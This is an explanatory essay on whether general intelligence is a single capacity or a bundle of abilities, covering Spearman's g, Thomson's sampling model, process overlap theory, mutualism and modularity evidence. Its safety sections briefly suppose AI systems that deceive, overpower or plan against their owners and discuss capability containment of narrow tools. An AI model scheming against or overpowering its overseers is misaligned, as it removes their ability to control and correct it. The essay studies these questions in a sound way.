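# Is general intelligence one capacity or a bundle, and does the answer favour narrow AI tools?

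## What does it mean to say that intelligence is one capacity or a bundle?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental work. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether people have a single such ability or a collection of separate ones, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have much the same argument about machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Today's AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play chess, write computer programs and answer medical questions. They are clearly broader than Deep Blue, but it is unclear whether each model applies one ability to all three tasks or has separate chess, coding and medical abilities that have little to do with each other.

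The answer matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. If engineers could build an AI system that was brilliant at chemistry but incompetent at everything else, they might get much of the benefit of AI without building something able to deceive or overpower them. Whether they can depends partly on how closely different abilities are linked.

### Four meanings of "general"

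People in this debate use "general" to mean at least four different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

The simplest meaning of general intelligence is breadth of performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree and implies nothing about how the system works inside. They also doubt that anyone can reduce it to one number, because there is no neutral way to list every possible goal and environment and decide how much each should count. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a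 partial solution based on how an agent's successes are spread over tasks of rising difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it is highly general, even if that level is low. They treat the level it reaches as a separate quantity, which they call capability.

A second meaning is correlation across individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises this pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026), it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. It describes how people differ from one another, and the correlations it summarises cannot be calculated from one person's scores. Even so, Legg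 and Hutter noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that some researchers define intelligence as *g*, which turns a fact about a population into a property of each member.

Others mean a shared mechanism, some part or process inside one individual that is used in many domains. If such a mechanism existed and varied from person to person, one would expect to see a general factor, but other arrangements produce the same pattern. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), draws a comparison with sport. People's results on a range of physical tests would all correlate, and the analysis would yield a factor that matched the everyday idea of physical fitness. Lung capacity might partly explain that factor, but nobody would conclude that the body contains a fitness organ. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises AI research for assuming that *g* is a cause of human performance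 and then looking for the same cause in machines.

Finally, "general" can refer to learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. By this definition, a system's generality depends on how readily it learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. A newborn child, for example, has this capacity to a high degree, though it can do almost nothing yet.

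A shop full of smartphones shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose every phone has a chess program, a route finder, a translator and a calculator, each from a different company. Each phone has some breadth, but none can learn a fifth task. The four programs share no method, and deleting the chess program doesn't affect the translator. Now suppose the phones differ in processor speed and all take timed tests. Phones that do well at chess will also do well at finding routes, scores on all four tasks will correlate, and a statistician will be able to extract a general factor. That factor reflects processor speed and doesn't show whether chess and translation are the same skill.

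The opposite case is a thousand exact copies of one AI model that uses the same internal process for every task. Because the copies do not differ, their scores on different tasks do not correlate, and a general factor cannot be extracted even though all the tasks rely on one mechanism.

The processor is a shared mechanism only in a thin sense, because it supplies a shared resource, such as speed or memory, rather than a shared method for solving problems. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson relied on a similar distinction when he discussed human test scores. He granted that mental abilities correlate across very different tasks, but listed explanations that do not require high scorers to have a special brain design. Some overall resource in brain chemistry might vary from person to person, abilities might complement one another, or people with different talents might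 tend to marry each other, so that their children inherit both. Which explanation fits the human evidence is a question for psychology, but because such explanations are possible, the correlation alone does not show that the abilities share a common method.

### Parts, tools and agents

A module is a part of a mind or model that does one kind of work and can be damaged, removed or improved largely on its own. Some evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists mostly of modules. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum essay that favours the opposite view, quotes their picture of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate programs for recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators.

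Researchers look for modules using evidence of dissociation and transfer. In a dissociation, a person, animal or model lacks one ability while another is intact, which suggests that separate parts support them. In transfer, training on one task improves performance on another, which suggests that the tasks draw on something in common. "Far" transfer, between quite different tasks, is more informative because transfer between similar tasks, such as addition and subtraction, is expected. Skills may also be stored in a way that neither "module" nor "capacity" describes well. In a distributed representation, a network stores a skill across many of its parts, so no separate part holds it. Two skills that do quite different things may then still be very hard to separate.

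The basic contrast among whole AI systems is between a narrow system, competent in only one domain, and a general-purpose model, a single model competent across many unrelated domains. Deep Blue was narrow, however well it played chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. A composite system joins several narrow components to cover many domains, as the programs on the phone do. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected narrow AI to grow broader partly in this way, as engineers combined more and more methods into larger designs.

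Whether a system is narrow or general is a different question from whether it is a tool or an agent. Tool AI answers or computes when someone asks, and leaves decisions and actions to people. An agent pursues a goal through a sequence of actions of its own. All four combinations are possible:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess engine that suggests moves to a player studying a game | Software that drives a car |
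| **General** | A chatbot that answers questions on law, code and medicine and does nothing else | The same model with a computer, a goal and permission to work unattended |

The bottom row matters most for safety, because the two entries can be the same model. A company can turn its general tool into a general agent by connecting it to other software and giving it a task. But nobody can make Deep Blue competent at medicine by changing how they use it. So an argument that tools are safer than agents does not by itself favour narrow systems. Nor does an argument for narrow systems rule out narrow agents, some of which control cars or weapons.

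Capability containment means limiting what an AI system is able to do, rather than shaping its goals. For example, a developer might attempt containment by keeping virology out of a model's training material, in the hope that the model will never learn it. Training the model to refuse questions about viruses is not containment, since the model may still have the knowledge.

### One algorithm or many

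The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* frames the dispute in a way that applies directly to AI. It borrows a definition of general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. An optimiser is any procedure that searches possible options for ones that score well on some goal. The question is then what a general optimiser is made of.

Under the compact hypothesis, some single algorithms that are not assembled from narrower ones work efficiently in all or most real-world domains, though not necessarily in every domain a mathematician could invent. Efficiency matters because random guessing will also solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers if it runs for long enough. A short definition is not enough to make something compact. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, has a brief mathematical definition but fails the post's test of compactness.

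Under the ensemble hypothesis, algorithms of that kind do not exist or are too slow to be useful. A general intelligence is instead a collection of narrow optimisers, plus something that picks the right ones for each problem, combines their results, and perhaps builds new ones when none fits. Some optimisers may work in several domains, and some domains may need more than one.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly over transfer. If prediction is compact, a system that gets better at predicting the weather by improving its general method should also get better at predicting share prices and elections. In an ensemble, the system has to learn each subject separately, and progress in one does little to improve the others. The post argues that AI would therefore improve much more slowly in an ensemble world, because each investment improves performance in only one domain. This argument is shaky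 because it relies on a calculation of diminishing returns that the author says holds for situations resembling bets and may fail elsewhere. A commenter also asked why an AI that can run many copies of itself in parallel should not learn all the domains, and an ensemble can be very broad if someone pays for enough specialists.

The author tentatively favours the ensemble view, for two reasons. One is that the human brain has dedicated machinery for tasks as specific as telling faces apart. The other is the no free lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results showing that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on others. The usual reply is that real-world problems are a structured subset of all possible problems, and a method suited to that structure can do better on nearly all the problems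 that matter. The theorems therefore don't settle which hypothesis is right, because that depends on how much usable structure different real domains share.

A commenter described three kinds of mind where the post had two, which is probably the most important correction to the scheme. A simple mind applies one process to everything. A specialised ensemble has a fixed set of skills and can do little beyond them. A universally adaptable mind falls between the two, because it needs a special process for each kind of task but can create one when needed. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly referred to this middle kind.

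If so, the hypothesis allows for more generality than its name suggests, because something that can build a specialist for almost any task has a general capacity to learn. According to the hypothesis, though, the finished skills don't share a method. An adaptable mind could therefore have a single capacity for learning but use a bundle of separate skills to perform tasks. Improving its learning process would help it master the next subject faster without making it any better at the subjects it already knew.

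The same disagreement ran through a better-known debate in 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might, partly because he saw general thinking as the product of a powerful underlying design, of the kind that separates humans from chimpanzees. Hanson thought a mind's design matters much less than its content, the large store of particular knowledge and routines it has accumulated. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still held that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

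In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky later cited the game of Go in support of his position. He observed that DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and reached a superhuman level after three days of play against itself. This counts against the idea that stored human expertise is indispensable. It is weaker evidence that one design covers many domains, since, as Yudkowsky also wrote, the program was clearly not a general AI. It was a very strong narrow system, which is consistent with the bundle view. It is harder to say whether such systems are possible outside board games, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have disagreed over the more basic question of whether human intelligence is general.

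### From the structure of intelligence to the safety of AI

People on both sides tend to draw a practical conclusion from their view of intelligence. Those who see it as one capacity argue that its abilities can't be separated, so an AI good enough to do original work in chemistry would also be good at persuasion and at planning against its owners. Strong narrow tools would then be hard or impossible to build, and attempts at capability containment would fail. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes an extreme version, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between: "Can't have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". Those who see intelligence as a bundle argue that builders could take the parts they want and leave out the rest.

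Even if intelligence is a single general capacity, it still needs information to learn from. Someone who becomes good at chess learns a great deal about particular arrangements of chess pieces, and that knowledge is of no use in Go, whatever kind of mind acquired it. So a system with one powerful way of learning might still lack a dangerous skill because it had never met the relevant facts. But if it learned fast, it could acquire the skill as soon as someone supplied those facts or it found them itself.

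Even if intelligence is a bundle, it doesn't follow that we can choose which parts to build. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate (2013), Yudkowsky accepted that the human brain contains a variety of specialised systems, but argued that they produce human abilities by working together. He compared them to the specialised firms in an economy. No economy could make toasters as well as ours does while being unable to make a dishwasher or a light bulb, because the mines, power stations and machine shops needed for toasters also serve everything else. Chess might be an exception, because Deep Blue won in an inhuman way that needed no such supporting systems, but Yudkowsky thought biological research would need most of them. The bundle view therefore supports strong narrow tools only where the wanted skill can do without the unwanted ones, which could vary by domain.

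## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

Psychologists first studied the links between human abilities by giving the same people several tests and comparing the scores. Spearman published the founding study in 1904. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school that trained pupils for Harrow. For the preparatory school boys he had exam results in four subjects, a ranking of musical ability, and a measure of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rank people in exactly the same order, and 0 means that knowing one does not help to predict the other. All fifteen correlations were positive:

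| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Maths** | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman noticed that the correlations also fall in a regular order, as they would if a single factor produced them all. If so, the correlation between two tests equals the product of each test's correlation with the factor. The correlations for classics should then exceed those for English by the same ratio, whichever third measure is used. In the table the ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.24 for music, 1.22 for pitch and 1.09 for mathematics. These ratios are close to constant, but the sample was tiny, and the pitch figures come from just 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons.

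Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for a bundle, and he declined to discuss what the function might be. But after correcting for measurement error, he decided that the element common to measures of school ability was identical to the element common to the sensory tests, with a correlation of 1. One of his two formulas gave 1.01 for the village children and 1.04 for the preparatory school boys. No true correlation can exceed 1, so these values mostly show how imprecise the correction was with about two dozen children.

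Spearman also found that similar tests had something extra in common that the general factor did not cover. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair shared only 74 per cent of its variation with the element common to the French pair. Later researchers found many such clusters, and in 1993 the psychologist John Carroll arranged them in a hierarchy after surveying decades of studies. Narrow abilities are at the bottom and broad ones are in the middle. The broad ones include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have built up by learning. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and *g*, at the top, summarises those correlations.

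### Calculating a general factor

To extract a general factor, a statistician looks for the weighted total of the test scores that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. Suppose that there are *k* tests, that every pair correlates at *r*, and that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 1. The tests then have *k* units of variance between them. The best total gives each test equal weight and has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Its share of the whole is therefore:

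(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With ten tests that correlate at 0.3, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37 per cent. At 0.5 it is 55 per cent. Psychologists usually report 40 to 60 per cent, which for ten tests requires an average correlation between about 0.33 and 0.56. Real correlations vary, but using their average in the formula gives a good approximation. The fifteen correlations among Spearman's six measures average 0.61, which gives 68 per cent. This is above the usual range, probably because four of the measures were school exams.

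The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests and how closely they correlate. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the first component explains 44 per cent of the variance in five tests but only 34 per cent in twenty. Even with ten unrelated tests, it explains 10 per cent. Percentages from test batteries of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

This calculation uses only the correlations. Any process that makes ten tests correlate at 0.3 will produce a general factor that explains 37 per cent of the variance, so the percentage cannot show which process caused the correlations.

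### The case for *g* as a cause

Many psychologists nevertheless think that *g* corresponds to something real, a single underlying property that varies between people and raises or lowers their performance on every test. Candidates include how fast the brain processes information, how efficiently its nerve cells work, and how much information a person can hold in mind and use at once (working memory).

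They can point out that *g* depends little on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* cites a 2004 finding that general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95. If *g* were an accident of one set of tests, a different set should give a different factor. *g* also predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Researchers have also reported general factors in mice and in AI models.

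Genetic studies add a third kind of evidence. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with their genetic differences. Twin studies put it at between 0.5 and 0.8 for cognitive tests, IQ and *g*. By comparing one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on a different test, researchers can also estimate how far the same genes matter for different abilities. They can now study this with DNA too, as Javier de la Fuente and colleagues did for seven cognitive tests in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits inferred from molecular data* (2021). A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variation in scores. The share ranged from 9 to 95 per cent across the tests, so some abilities had a largely separate genetic basis.

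These findings make it very unlikely that *g* is an artefact of how psychologists write tests. They are much weaker evidence that *g* is a single capacity, because models with no general ability can produce all the same findings.

### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the first such model in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and that people differ in the strength of each one. Each test draws on 300 of them at random, and a person's score is the total strength of those 300. On average, two tests share 30 per cent of their elements, or 90, so their scores correlate at 90/300, or 0.3.

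The same reasoning works for any numbers. If each test draws on a fraction *p* of *N* elements, each score has a variance of *pN* and two scores share a variance of *p*²*N*. The expected correlation is *p*²*N*/*pN*, which is *p*. With *p* at 0.3 and ten tests, the earlier formula gives a general factor that explains 37 per cent of the variance. Yet almost no element enters all ten tests, since the chance that a particular one does is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

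Thomson's model also reproduces much of the evidence for a causal *g*. Total scores on two separate batteries of ten such tests would correlate at 0.81, and totals on two batteries of fifty would correlate at 0.96, because large batteries draw on nearly the same elements. The totals would predict success at school or work if those also required many of the elements. A gene that affected one element would affect every test that used it, so geneticists would also find a shared genetic component.

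*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections, from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, to the model in which tests correlate because they share elements. First, tests that use few elements should be poor measures of *g*, but some very narrow tests are good ones. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look alike, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, damage to widely shared elements should do general harm, but brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest.

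The first two objections rely on guesses about which elements a test uses, and a test that looks simple may use many. A more serious problem is that Thomson never specified what the elements were, so overlap can explain almost any pattern of correlations. The simplest version of the model also has no clusters of similar tests, so it cannot explain Carroll's middle level.

### Process overlap theory

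Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fix both faults in 2016 with process overlap theory. They replaced Thomson's unspecified elements with processes that psychologists study in experiments on attention and working memory. Some of these processes handle only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention whatever the material. They include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and updating the contents of memory.

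Nearly all mental tests use some executive processes, so their scores correlate. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more closely with each other than with spatial tests. Burgoyne (2022) explains the clusters found in factor analysis the same way. This theory does not include a general ability, because no single process is needed for every item on every test.

The theory also makes a claim about how processes combine. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but strength in spatial processes cannot make up for weakness in executive ones. Conway and colleagues express this by multiplying two probabilities. For an item that needs both kinds of process, the chance of a correct answer is:

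*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁)) × 1/(1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂))

Here θ₁ is the person's executive ability and b₁ is the item's executive difficulty, while θ₂ and b₂ are the spatial equivalents. If both abilities match the difficulty, each term is 0.5 and the person has a 25 per cent chance of answering correctly. Someone 2 points above the spatial difficulty but 2 points below the executive difficulty has only about a 10 per cent chance (0.88 × 0.12). Doubling the spatial advantage to 4 points raises this to just under 12 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on every kind of test, however strong the person's other abilities are.

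If this is right, fluid reasoning tests should be the best measures of *g*, since they make the heaviest executive demands. Studies do find that fluid reasoning and *g* are very closely related. A single-cause theory is compatible with this result but gives no particular reason to expect it. Correlations between tests should also be weaker among people of high ability, because once someone's executive processes are good enough for almost any item, their scores depend mostly on their separate verbal and spatial skills. Some studies have found this pattern, but van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2006 that others had failed to replicate it.

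Conway and colleagues checked the logic by simulating 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, and giving them nine tests with verbal, spatial or fluid reasoning items. A standard statistical model with three broad abilities and *g* above them fitted the results very well in all 200 runs. The simulation shows that a good fit for Carroll's kind of hierarchy does not prove that there is a general ability.

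The theory matched data from real people less well than simulated data. It predicts that several executive processes each contribute independently to *g*, and in the simulation three of them each explained about 16 per cent of the variance in *g*. The researchers then reanalysed three earlier datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people, with some overlap between the last two. Only updating the contents of memory predicted *g* independently. Suppressing automatic responses and switching between tasks did not, and the model fitted two of the three datasets poorly.

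Conway and colleagues blame the tasks, which they think mix several processes. That is plausible, because classic attention tasks were designed for experiments and are often poor at measuring differences between people. Still, the prediction failed in the data they had, and the theory will be hard to test until someone finds tasks that mix fewer processes.

More recently, Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, varied how much a single task required people to combine relations and how much it required them to control attention. They tested 146 people in the main study and concluded that the two processes matter for fluid intelligence in combination but not alone. This fits a theory of several processes better than the idea that attention control by itself is *g*. The study covers only fluid reasoning, so it does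 not explain the whole positive manifold.

Researchers also describe the theory in conflicting ways. The formula that Conway and colleagues use allows one executive process to make up for another, but *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* says this cannot happen. If executive processes can freely replace one another, their total behaves much like a single general resource, which brings the theory closer to the view it opposes.

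### Mutualism

In both Thomson's model and process overlap theory, tests correlate because they use some of the same parts. Van der Maas and colleagues, then at the University of Amsterdam, proposed that abilities could start out entirely separate and come to correlate because each helps the others to grow. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The researchers call this mutualism, after the ecological term for species that benefit one another, and they adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

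dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability *i* grows. On the right, xᵢ is its present level, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on things like the size of the brain systems involved. Without the second term, the ability would grow quickly and then level off at Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from other abilities, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Growth stops when:

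xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. In the main simulation, 1,000 people had sixteen abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Every M was 0.05. In the solution for these values, abilities end at an average of 12 instead of 3 and correlate at 0.51. The first component explains 54 per cent of the variance, well within the range for real tests. Raising the limit of one ability by 1 point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19.

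In this model, the general factor reflects a person's limits taken together. Two people may have the same *g* even though one has an exceptional limit for memory and the other for language. A single-cause theory implies that they are alike in the property that produces *g*. The model can also produce Carroll's clusters if abilities help their close relatives more than distant ones. Some pairs of abilities can even hinder each other, as long as most pairs help.

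The objection from brain damage is weaker against mutualism than against Thomson's model. An ability may depend on others while it develops but not afterwards, so an injury to an adult can remove one ability and leave the rest. If that is right, such injuries do not show that any of these abilities could have developed alone.

The genetic evidence is also compatible with mutualism. A gene that affects the limit of one ability will indirectly affect every other ability that this one helps, so unrelated genetic influences can produce a highly heritable *g*. Tests that measure *g* well also tend to be the most heritable, but the model reproduces this only with the extra assumption that the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly (0.01 to 0.09). Van der Maas and colleagues admit that larger correlations would undermine mutualism, since they use correlated limits to represent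 a single-cause theory.

### Tests of mutualism

If abilities begin separately and become linked through growth, *g* should be weak in infancy and strengthen in childhood. In line with this, one study of babies aged 7 and 12 months found much lower correlations between tests than are usual in older children. But tests for babies measure very different things from tests for adults, which could also explain the result.

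*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined the strength of *g* in 5,200 people aged from 2½ to 90. *g* strengthened a little until about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The paper concluded that mutualism was not confirmed. This counts against the theory but hardly refutes it, because van der Maas and colleagues had shown that with slightly stronger links between abilities, *g* reaches full strength very early and then stays level. Their simulation of a single cause also produced a *g* that strengthened with age, so a clear rise would not have shown which theory was right either.

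A more direct test is to follow children over time and see whether a gain in one ability leads to later gains in another. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on fluid intelligence and on associative learning, which involves forming connections between pieces of information. They then checked whether a child who was above their own usual level in one ability tended to do better in the other at the next test. They found effects in both directions and concluded that the abilities reinforce each other.

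In August 2026 a commentary, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, used simulated reanalyses to dispute that conclusion. Caution seems right, because comparing children with their own usual level removes the influence of stable differences between them, but not of everything that changes from year to year. Better teaching, for instance, could raise one ability quickly and the other more slowly, which would look like one ability helping the other. Many earlier studies were weaker still. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* notes that they often had only two rounds of testing, small or selective samples, or crude measures such as school grades.

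Mutualism therefore remains a good demonstration that *g* could arise without a general cause, with only weak evidence that it actually does.

### Differences between people and processes inside one person

The dispute is also hard to settle for a more basic reason, which is that it concerns what happens inside each person, while nearly all the evidence for *g* describes how people differ. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor can account for differences between people without describing any process within a single person.

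Typing shows that a pattern across people can be reversed within each person. Faster typists usually make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Someone who had only compared typists with each other would wrongly conclude that typing faster makes a person more accurate.

A mechanism that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to *g*, as with the thousand identical copies of an AI model. Most intelligence tests depend on understanding instructions, for example, but almost every adult who takes them can do that. A single factor may also describe a population well even if its members solve the same problems by different methods. Researchers can safely infer how individuals think from how a population varies, or the reverse, only if everyone works in the same way and that way is stable over time. Statisticians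 call a process that meets these conditions ergodic.

In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the pattern of differences between children also describes how each child develops. In their broadest study, they gave 425 Greek children and teenagers tests of attention, memory, reasoning and self-awareness, and repeated them a year later. Those who scored well in one area tended to score well in others, with an average correlation of 0.54. If growth followed the same pattern, those who improved a lot in one area should also have improved a lot in the others, but the correlation between improvements averaged only 0.15.

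Age explains part of this gap. The participants were aged from about 4 to 17, and older children do better at almost everything. Once the researchers removed the effects of age and gender, the correlation between scores fell to about 0.16 and the correlation between improvements to about 0.06. Measures of improvement were also unreliable for some abilities, including working memory, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. The weak correlation between improvements is therefore suggestive evidence at best, but it counts against any theory in which one growing capacity improves all abilities together. It also gives little support to strong mutualism, since abilities that strongly help each other should tend to improve together.

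Their other studies had similar results. In one that tested children three times over two years, the pattern of correlations between tests hardly changed, but the children who improved generally in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, 5- to 7-year-olds trained their attention over 30 sessions, and abilities were linked substantially more weakly within each child than across children. Demetriou and colleagues still think the mind is more than a bundle. They believe that a common mechanism for finding and abstracting relations underlies *g*, but that different processes lead its development at different ages. Their evidence counts against inferring that mechanism directly from the correlations, but does not settle whether it exists.

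### The reply from defenders of a causal *g*

Defenders of a general cause can accept most of this. Thomson's model, process overlap theory and mutualism show that the positive manifold can be explained without a general cause, but they don't show that there isn't one. Conway and colleagues acknowledge this about their own simulation. Something can also cause differences between people without changing within any one person. If some people scored higher on every test because their nerve cells worked more efficiently, that would be an important fact about intelligence, even if each person's efficiency never changed.

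Defenders of *g* can also appeal to simplicity. A single underlying variable explains many correlations at once, whereas sixteen abilities that all influence one another have 240 links. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that they gave every link the same value in their main simulation, and that experiments could show which links are real. They also object that *g* is only simple because nobody has said what it is. This objection has some force, because Conway and colleagues report that researchers have equated *g* with processing speed, working memory, attention control and even the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. None of these proposals has won general acceptance. Van der Maas and colleagues say that finding a variable that correlated perfectly with *g* would be the best evidence against mutualism.

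The causal view is easier to defend if the general cause doesn't have to be a general problem-solving mechanism. Differences in test scores could come from poor health, for example, or from a large number of genes with small effects, since either could affect many parts of the brain at once. This version could also be combined with the other explanations, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that a full account may need some general influences, some overlap between tests and some mutual reinforcement between abilities.

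Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, prefer to treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarises many prices. Such an index can be very useful for prediction, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarises. If *g* is instead a cause, changing it in one person should change all of that person's abilities together. Testing this requires evidence from interventions and injuries, not just scores from a single round of testing.

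## Do brain damage, brain imaging and training reveal separate parts of the human mind?

If the mind consists of separate parts, an injury should sometimes destroy one ability and spare the others, and practice at one skill should do little for unrelated skills. If all thinking draws on one general resource, some injuries should lower performance on everything. Evidence supports both predictions, which suggests that people have many specialised abilities and also something these abilities share.

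### Two theories of mental modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the best-known theory of modules in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He thought that perception and language depend on modules, but that forming beliefs and making plans do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine typical features of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module uses only its own input and its own stored information. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

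Fodor argued that beliefs can't be formed by a system with access to only a small part of a person's knowledge, because anything the person knows might turn out to be relevant to what they should believe next. A fact about plants could, in principle, bear on a question in astronomy. People also judge how well a new idea fits with everything else they think, which such a system could not do. Fodor therefore expected the central part of the mind to have no distinct location in the brain, and doubted that neuroscientists would ever learn much about it.

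The main objection to Fodor's theory is that perception is less sealed off than he claimed. People who see one flash of light while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, and no single module plausibly handles both sight and sound. In another experiment, researchers removed the first sound of a word from a recorded sentence, leaving only "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence ended with "axle" and "peel" when it ended with "orange", so the sentence's meaning affected what they heard. Fodor's defenders reply that many apparent effects of knowledge on perception are really effects on attention or judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case against him as weaker than his critics suggest. Either way, a part of the mind can do one kind of work and fail by itself without being completely sealed off.

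The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further than Fodor. They argued that reasoning and decision-making also depend on modules, a view known as massive modularity. Our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and choosing mates. If a specialised system solves each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, natural selection should have produced many specialised systems.

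The philosopher Richard Samuels argued that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised mechanisms. A cook with a shelf of recipes, for example, doesn't need a separate brain system for each dish. Specialised knowledge is therefore not good evidence of specialised machinery. Some later supporters of massive modularity have also broadened the definition of a module to cover almost any mechanism with a particular function. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it then predicts much less about which abilities people can lose separately.

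### Losing one ability and keeping another

Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia, though they see well and have no other obvious mental impairment. This suggests that the brain has a separate system for faces. A simpler explanation is that mild damage to a general recognition system affects faces first, because faces are very similar to one another and may be harder to tell apart than a chair and a table.

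Two patients make it unlikely that brain damage can impair face recognition alone simply because faces are harder to recognise than objects. In 1993 the neuropsychologists McNeil and Warrington described a man, known as W.J., who took up sheep farming after strokes had left him unable to recognise people's faces. He learned to recognise many of his sheep, and in tests he remembered sheep's faces better than human ones. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the opposite case, a man known as C.K. who could no longer identify many ordinary objects after a head injury but still recognised faces normally. If faces were simply harder, nobody should lose the ability to recognise objects and still recognise faces. Psychologists call a pair of opposite cases like this a double dissociation.

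The purpose of the face system is less clear. The brain region most closely associated with faces, the fusiform face area, also responds to cars and birds, so it may help people tell apart any similar things they know well. W.J. could tell his sheep apart but not his friends, which is evidence against this broader account.

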